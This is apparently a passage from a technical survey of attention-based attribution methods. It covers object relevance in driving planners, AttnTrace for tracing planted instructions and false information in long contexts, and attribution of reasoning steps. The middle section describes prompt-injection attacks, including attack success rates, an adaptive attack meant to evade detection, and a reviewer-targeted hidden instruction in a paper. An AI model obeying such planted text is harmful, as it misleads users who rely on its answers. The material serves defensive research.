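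The low recall in scenes with two relevant objects has a different cause. At a threshold of 1.1, the method flags a second object only if its score is within about 10% of the highest score. If it flags only one object, recall can't exceed 50%, and the measured values are just below that. If it flagged exactly one object in each of these scenes, that object was relevant at least 95% of the time. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude that attention has a limited ability to identify several relevant objects, but their threshold could produce the same numbers even if the second relevant object always ranked second. Checking whether the two highest-scoring objects in these scenes are the relevant ones would settle the question.

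The fall from 98.3% to about 85% for a single relevant object is better evidence against attention, because a threshold of 1.1 flags the top object in most scenes. At intersections, some other object must often have ranked above the one that changed the plan. Missing about one in seven relevant objects would be a serious failure for a system that uses attention to decide which objects to track closely.

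Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared how clearly each measure separates relevant from irrelevant objects, using only scenes where all three attention scores had found every relevant object. They divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for removal than for attention. This is a weak objection to using attention to rank objects, because softmax always gives an irrelevant object some weight, while removing it can leave the model's output almost unchanged.

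The paper describes its results as consistent with the 2019 studies of language models and calls attention a correlational measure of relevance, not a causal one. More specifically, the figures support the conclusion that summed attention usually identifies the object that matters on simple roads, does so less reliably at intersections, and gives little warning when nothing matters. It is unclear how much of this success is due to attention, because the study has no simple baseline, such as always choosing the nearest car ahead.

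### Two cars that block the same turn

Removing one object at a time misses redundant objects, as it does with redundant passages. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two others approach. Removing either approaching car doesn't change what the first car does, because it still has to wait for the other. The paper's method instead starts from an empty road and adds one object at a time. Each approaching car then forces a stop on its own, so both count as relevant.

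The study of PlanT 2.0 nevertheless removed road users one at a time. If attention flagged both approaching cars in such a scene, they would count as two false alarms. This problem affects intersections most, so the true precision there may be higher than the figure in the table.

Adding each object alone to an empty road has the opposite fault, because it can overstate an object's influence. If two cars are queuing ahead, the farther one would make the planner brake if it were alone, but in the real scene the nearer one may already determine the speed. Shapley values are a compromise, averaging each object's effect over all the orders in which the objects could be added. If the car would drive at 8 m/s on an empty road and either of two approaching vehicles would be enough to make it stop, removal gives each vehicle a score of 0 m/s, adding gives each 8, and Shapley values give each 4.

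*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) describes a search over sets of image regions for camera-based planners. It rewards a set if keeping only those regions preserves the plan and if removing them changes the plan. At the T-junction, keeping only the first approaching car would preserve the stop, but both cars would have to be removed to change the plan, so the reward would favor selecting both.

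Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also tested only one model in one simulator. In *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), Jost, Paparusso and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each surrounding road user helps models predict where a vehicle will go. They trained several models from different random starting values and found that the same road user could help one model and mislead another of the same design. These models predict other vehicles' movements instead of planning their own, but the finding is a reason to repeat the attention study with several separately trained copies of PlanT 2.0.

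### Scores the study left out

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez left out gradient methods because of their delay. Norms and contribution weights need only one forward pass, so delay is no reason to leave them out. They would show whether the attention on an irrelevant car ahead carries any information into the plan.

Learned head coefficients would also be fast enough once trained. The data for training them already exist, since the study measured the effect of removing every object in more than 80,000 scenes. Using separate sets of 64 coefficients for speed and steering would require learning only 128 numbers, and steering would no longer get ten times the weight of speed. Testing the coefficients on a map not used for training would show whether they work on new roads.

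Another option is to predict relevance without looking inside the planner. Lusvarghi and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on 10,000 scenes at a single T-junction. The trees use the positions, speeds and directions of the car and an object to predict how far the object would shift the trajectory planned by Autoware, an open-source driving system. On held-out data, the typical error was 0.5 m, for shifts of up to 10.4 m. The model takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, while Autoware needs about 160 milliseconds to compute a new trajectory for each one. For 30 objects, that is 27 milliseconds instead of almost five seconds.

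For a planner as small as PlanT, direct removal may be fast enough for many purposes. The largest 2022 version took 10.8 milliseconds per forward pass on a graphics card, so removing 30 objects one at a time would take about a third of a second, or less if the card processed several altered scenes at once. That is slow for a moving car, but fast enough for a developer who wants to know afterwards why the car braked.

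## Tracing long contexts and reasoning steps

A planner on a busy road has perhaps 30 objects to rank. A language model answering from a long document may have several hundred passages, and a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, adds a hundred or more sentences. Each passage or sentence gets only a small part of the attention. Some repeat the same information, and others affect the answer only through a sentence the model wrote between them and the answer.

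### Why attention spreads over similar texts

Someone who wants to manipulate a model's answer may plant several texts in its context, either as instructions or as false information. Wang and colleagues developed AttnTrace to find such texts. They noticed that average attention is worse at finding them when several call for the same output.

If *m* tokens have identical key vectors, a query gives them all the same score, so softmax gives them all the same weight. The weights in a row sum to 1, so each of these tokens gets at most 1/*m*. Ten such tokens get at most 0.1 each, however well they match the query.

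The keys of planted texts are similar but not identical. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the *m* tokens' scores before the softmax, the largest weight among them satisfies

$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,\exp\left(-\sqrt{2m}\;\sigma\right)}, \qquad \sigma \le \|q\|\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{d}}$$

Here *q* is the query, *d* is its number of entries, and $\lambda$ is the variance of the *m* keys in the direction in which they vary most. The more alike the keys are, the closer the limit comes to 1/*m*, and it equals 1/*m* when they are identical ($\lambda = 0$). The proof starts from the gap $\Delta$ between the highest and lowest of the *m* scores. Each of the other *m* − 1 exponentials is at least $e^{-\Delta}$ times the largest one, so the largest weight is at most $1/(1+(m-1)e^{-\Delta})$. The gap can't exceed $\sqrt{2m}\,\sigma$, which gives the formula.

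The limit is only useful for nearly identical keys. With ten tokens, it is 0.15 if $\sigma$ is 0.1 but 0.91 if $\sigma$ is 1. For any fixed $\sigma$ above zero, it rises back towards 1 when *m* gets very large. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from a measurement. They replaced clean texts with planted ones, keeping the context the same length, and found that the largest weight on any token of the planted texts fell steadily as the number of planted texts grew.

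Smaller weights don't by themselves spoil a ranking, because within one head the clean texts' weights shrink too. The trouble starts when the score also includes heads that attend to something else. Suppose each text has one token, and head 1 gives every planted text a score of 3 and every clean text a score of 0. Head 2 always gives a weight of 0.2 to one particular clean text and the rest to the start marker. Averaging the two heads gives:

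| Texts in the context | Each planted text | The clean text that head 2 attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 planted, 49 clean | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 5 planted, 45 clean | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 2 planted, 18 clean | 0.17 | 0.11 |

A single planted text ranks first, but when there are five, they all rank below the clean text. In a smaller context with only two planted texts, these rank highest again.

### Scoring random subsets of the context

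AttnTrace therefore scores many small contexts. It draws 40% of the texts at random, gives the model this subset followed by the original answer, and scores each text by the mean weight on its five most attended tokens, as described earlier. It does this 30 times and combines the results. If $C_b$ is the subset in draw *b* and *B* is the number of draws, the final score of text *E* is

$$\text{score}(E) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b\,:\,E \in C_b} \text{score}_K(E;\, C_b)$$

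If 5 of 50 texts are planted, a subset of 20 contains two of them on average, as in the last row of the table.

The best subset size is a compromise. If there is only one planted text, 60% of the subsets don't contain it, and the attention weights in those runs provide no information about it. Larger subsets include it more often but bring back the competition between similar texts. In the experiments, precision and recall rose with subset size, levelled off, and then fell as the subsets approached the full context.

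The formula also adds some avoidable noise. It divides by 30 for every text, although a text appears in only about 12 subsets on average, give or take 3. A text drawn 15 times will score higher than one that receives the same attention but is drawn 9 times. Dividing by the number of subsets each text appears in would fix this.

Shorter contexts also save memory. For a context of 30,000 tokens, AttnTrace needed 39.9 GB of graphics memory, a little over half of what the plain average needed.

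### How well AttnTrace finds planted texts

The main competitor, TracLLM, comes from some of the same researchers. It searches a long context step by step for influential texts, without testing every combination. It also combines three removal-based scores: the answer's probability given one text alone, the leave-one-out drop, and an estimated Shapley value.

The table shows precision and recall when each method flags five texts, using Llama-3.1-8B. The planted instructions were in contexts from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. The false information was among 50 texts retrieved for HotpotQA questions.

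| Method | Instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | False information (HotpotQA) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 / 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170.2 |
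| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 |

On MuSiQue, the same instruction appeared five times in a context of about 11,000 words, which was split into 100-word segments. Some copies ran across two segments, so there were about six segments to find, and a method that flags five can't reach a recall much above 0.8. Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy leaves the other four in place.

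AttnTrace was clearly more accurate on false information. On planted instructions, its main advantage over TracLLM was speed, and the simple method of giving the model each text alone was faster still and nearly as accurate. With another model, Qwen-2-7B, the precision of AttnTrace and TracLLM differed by no more than 0.01 on all three planted-instruction datasets, while AttnTrace led by 0.99 to 0.89 on HotpotQA.

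With Llama, AT2 did better than average attention on all three datasets with planted instructions but worse on all three with false information. Wang and colleagues suspect two causes: attention spreads over similar texts, and AT2's head coefficients don't transfer well between tasks. The spreading also affects average attention, so the coefficients are the more likely reason AT2 did worse.

RAGOrigin, a method designed for retrieval systems, did slightly better than AttnTrace on HotpotQA (0.97) in half the time. It scores each text independently, which works when each planted text is effective on its own. When four planted pieces worked only in combination, RAGOrigin's recall on MuSiQue was 0.37, compared with 0.87 for AttnTrace. However, this test left the user's own instruction out of the prompt, because current models mostly resisted the attack when it was included.

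Removing the flagged texts also changed the outputs. When each MuSiQue context contained three copies of an attacker's instruction, 77% of Llama's answers were the ones the attacker wanted. Removing the five highest-scoring segments reduced this to 1%. When false information was planted in another question set, NQ, removal reduced the share from 49% to 4%, slightly below the 6% measured with nothing planted.

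An attacker who knows about AttnTrace could try to write texts that change the output but receive low attention weights. Wang and colleagues ran an automatic search for such texts on 50 questions, and AttnTrace still found the planted text every time. Pruthi and colleagues hid a model's reliance on certain words, but they did it by training the model, while this attacker could change only the text. The result is encouraging, although a different search might succeed.

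The scores can also help other tools. DataSentinel, a program that detects planted instructions, wrongly flagged every clean context in the long-context test. When it checked only the three highest-scoring segments, it flagged 6% of the clean contexts but missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on the type of attack.

### Tracing a closed model with an open one

An open model can trace a closed model's answers. In the tests with three planted instructions, Llama-3.1-8B found 93% of the relevant segments for its own answers, 92% for GPT-5's, 91% for Gemini-2.0-Flash's and 88% for Claude-Haiku-3.5's. In the tests with planted false information, it found at least 93% of the relevant segments for every closed model.

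Wang and colleagues also tried this on a published research paper containing a hidden instruction to reviewers who use language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote an enthusiastic review of the paper. AttnTrace, again using Llama, took 36 seconds to rank the segments of the 18,350-word paper and ranked the one with the hidden instruction first.

In less favourable cases, a user can check the stand-in by removing the highest-scoring texts, asking the closed model the question again, and seeing whether the answer changes. This requires only access to the closed model's outputs, though a model that samples its answers may need several runs. In the tests with false information, removing those texts lowered GPT-5's rate of attacker-chosen answers from 42% to 4%, the same rate as when no false information was planted.

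When the closed model reasons before it answers and the provider doesn't show the reasoning, the stand-in receives only the prompt and the final answer. Any passage that mattered because of an intermediate step may then look irrelevant.

### Heads that single out reasoning steps

When the reasoning is available, its sentences can be input entities too. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looked for sentences with an unusually large effect on the rest of the reasoning. The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

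For each head, they averaged the weights between all pairs of tokens in two sentences. If *a* is the later sentence and *b* the earlier one, this gives

$$M_{ab} = \frac{1}{|a|\,|b|}\sum_{i \in a}\sum_{j \in b} A[l,h,i,j]$$

A sentence's score in that head is the average of $M_{ab}$ over all sentences *a* that come at least four sentences later. This excludes attention between nearby sentences.

In some heads these scores are fairly even, while in others a few sentences score far higher than the rest. Bogdan and colleagues measured this with kurtosis and called the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the scores' distances from their mean, in units of the standard deviation. It is about 98 if one sentence out of 100 has a score of 1 and the others have 0, but only 1 if half have 1 and half have 0. Receiver heads can be found without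 any labelled sentences, unlike the heads that Nie and colleagues chose for separating essential from redundant steps.

Heads with high kurtosis on one half of the problem set tended to have high kurtosis on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads, but randomly chosen heads also had a correlation of 0.45.

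Some of the shared preference may reflect a sentence's position, which Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge as a confound. If a head spread its attention evenly over everything written so far in a solution of 144 equally long sentences, sentence 10 would score more than twice as high as sentence 100. This is because sentence 10's average includes early query steps, which had little else to attend to.

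Receiver heads gave the most attention to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to calculations. They also seem to matter somewhat more than other heads. Disabling the strongest 512 receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, reduced accuracy on 32 problems from 64% to 28%. Disabling 512 mostly different heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads disabled, the difference was small (49% against 53%).

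### How far attention agrees with resampling and blocking

To test whether the highlighted sentences matter, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. Of the continuations that started before it, they kept those whose next sentence had a different meaning from the original. A sentence is important if the two sets of continuations lead to different answers:

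$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced})\ \big\|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. In sentence 13 the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations with the correct answer jumped. A simpler test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, missed the importance of this sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion. That test tends to rate calculations as important, even ones the model would have made anyway once it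 had chosen its plan.

Resampling can also measure how much one sentence changes the chance that a later sentence appears. This effect, averaged over all sufficiently distant later sentences, had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the receiver-head scores. The scores therefore hint at which sentences matter, but they can't replace resampling.

The third test kept the written solution fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence in every head and layer, and measured how the model's predictions for each later token changed. Its agreement with resampling was also weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking measures a sentence's direct effect on fixed text, while resampling also counts the effects of everything the model writes differently afterwards. The low agreement between attention and resampling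 therefore doesn't show that attention is wrong about direct effects.

### Influence that passes through earlier steps

Suppose that in a math problem, Anna has three boxes of four apples (sentence 1) and gives away five (sentence 2). The model writes "She has 12 apples" and then "She has 7 left." The last step may depend on sentence 1 almost entirely through the number 12. A score based only on the direct link between the prompt and the last step would rank sentence 1 too low.

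Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow such indirect paths with a method called CAGE. It works with any method that scores a generated sentence against everything before it, including earlier generated sentences. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero, divides each row by its sum, and adds up the products along all paths:

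$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

*A* is the matrix of normalised scores and *I* is the identity matrix. The entries of $A^2$ cover paths through one intermediate sentence, those of $A^3$ cover paths through two, and so on. The sum has finitely many terms because each sentence depends only on earlier ones. Rollout multiplies matrices in a similar way, but it follows paths through the model's layers, while CAGE follows them through the text.

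In the example, suppose the scores are as follows:

| Generated step | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | "She has 12 apples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She has 12 apples" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "She has 7 left" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last step's direct score is higher for sentence 2 (0.3) than for sentence 1 (0.1). Adding the indirect path raises sentence 1 to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and sentence 2 to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

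Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five scoring methods and tested them on four Llama and Qwen models. They removed prompt sentences in order of score, highest first, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE improved on the direct scores in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16% for mathematics problems and 11% for two other datasets. Such a test can miss indirect influence if the intermediate steps stay in place, as in the earlier football example.

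CAGE's gains depended on the scores it started with. On MorehopQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, CAGE lowered the area under the probability curve (lower is better) for Qwen3-8B from 0.305 to 0.230 when the scores came from removing sentences. When they came from summed attention multiplied by integrated gradients, the area fell only from 0.383 to 0.369. Following paths can't correct poor scores, because errors in the individual scores carry over to every path that uses them.

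The paper's largest headline figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a different test, in which Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between 50% and 150% of an equal share of the attribution. With four original sentences, each should get between 0.125 and 0.375. The results from removing sentences are better evidence, because this test rewards an even spread although one sentence may matter more than another, and because all the inserted sentences read "Unrelated sentence."

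CAGE also cannot represent negative influence, because it replaces negative scores with zero. In the base-16 problem, for example, it misses that the early claim of 20 digits at first made the correct answer less likely. When Walker and Ewetz kept negative scores and skipped the normalisation, values exploded or cancelled along the paths, and the explanations usually got worse. For the attention-based scores, though, removing only the normalisation gave a marginally better result (0.346 against 0.351).

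*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to models that reason about images. It also adds up direct and indirect paths, and it scores each token by the attribution that passes through it as well as the attribution that starts there:

$$u_r = (1 + \text{In}_r)\,\text{Out}_r$$

$\text{In}_r$ is the total attribution that reaches token *r* from earlier tokens, and $\text{Out}_r$ is the attribution that flows from token *r* to the part of the answer under study. A reasoning step therefore scores high when it draws on earlier evidence and that evidence contributes to the answer through it.

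### Removing steps from a finished solution

Resampling is expensive. For a solution of 144 sentences, 100 continuations per sentence make 14,400 new pieces of reasoning. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the written solution instead and ask how each step depends on the earlier ones in that particular text. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence at a time from the prompt or the reasoning and records the change in the average log-probability of every later sentence. It then fits a linear model for each output sentence *t*:

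$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \beta_{s,t}\, z_s$$

Here $z_s$ is 1 if the earlier sentence *s* is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\beta_{s,t}$ is its score. One forward pass per sentence fills the matrix of scores, because each pass covers all later sentences at once. If the fit has no penalty for large coefficients, the default scores are leave-one-out effects.

Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked sentences together, up to 20% of those before the target, and measuring the area under the curve of log-probability drops. These are the results for the mathematics problems in GSM8K (higher is better, and values are comparable only within a column):

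| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Blocking attention, as in *Thought Anchors* | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking GPT-OSS-120B for a ranking, with an example | 135.8 | 142.6 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Changing attention in one layer | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

Across five datasets and four models, AttriCoT beat blocking in 19 of 20 comparisons. The test suits AttriCoT because both delete sentences and measure the log-probability of the same text, while blocking hides sentences and measures changes in the whole distribution over next tokens. Both methods beat the language model's ranking by a much larger margin, which is harder to explain by the choice of test. Even a large model that reads the solution is bad at identifying what another model's steps depended on.

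By these scores, the question's direct influence was high at the start of the reasoning, fell as the model built on its own steps, and generally rose again in the second half. Wei and colleagues interpret the rise as the model going back to the question to check its answer.

Leave-one-out misses redundant steps just as it misses redundant passages, and models often restate or recheck a result. Also deleting random pairs of sentences improved AttriCoT's results only slightly (from 216.7 to 218.6 for the 14-billion-parameter model). 150 sentences form 11,175 pairs, and the method tests about 150 of them, so it will usually miss the pair that states the same result.

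The method in the last row of the table tries to save forward passes. It sets the attention weights on a sentence to zero in a single layer, then uses a much smaller network in place of the remaining layers to estimate the effect on the output. It did far worse than deleting or blocking sentences, even at the best layer Wei and colleagues found. We can't infer much about summed attention from this result, because summed attention draws on all layers and changes nothing in the model. The comparison leaves out AT2, which would have been a stronger representative of attention-based methods, since it had already predicted the effects of removing reasoning steps well in another R1-based model.
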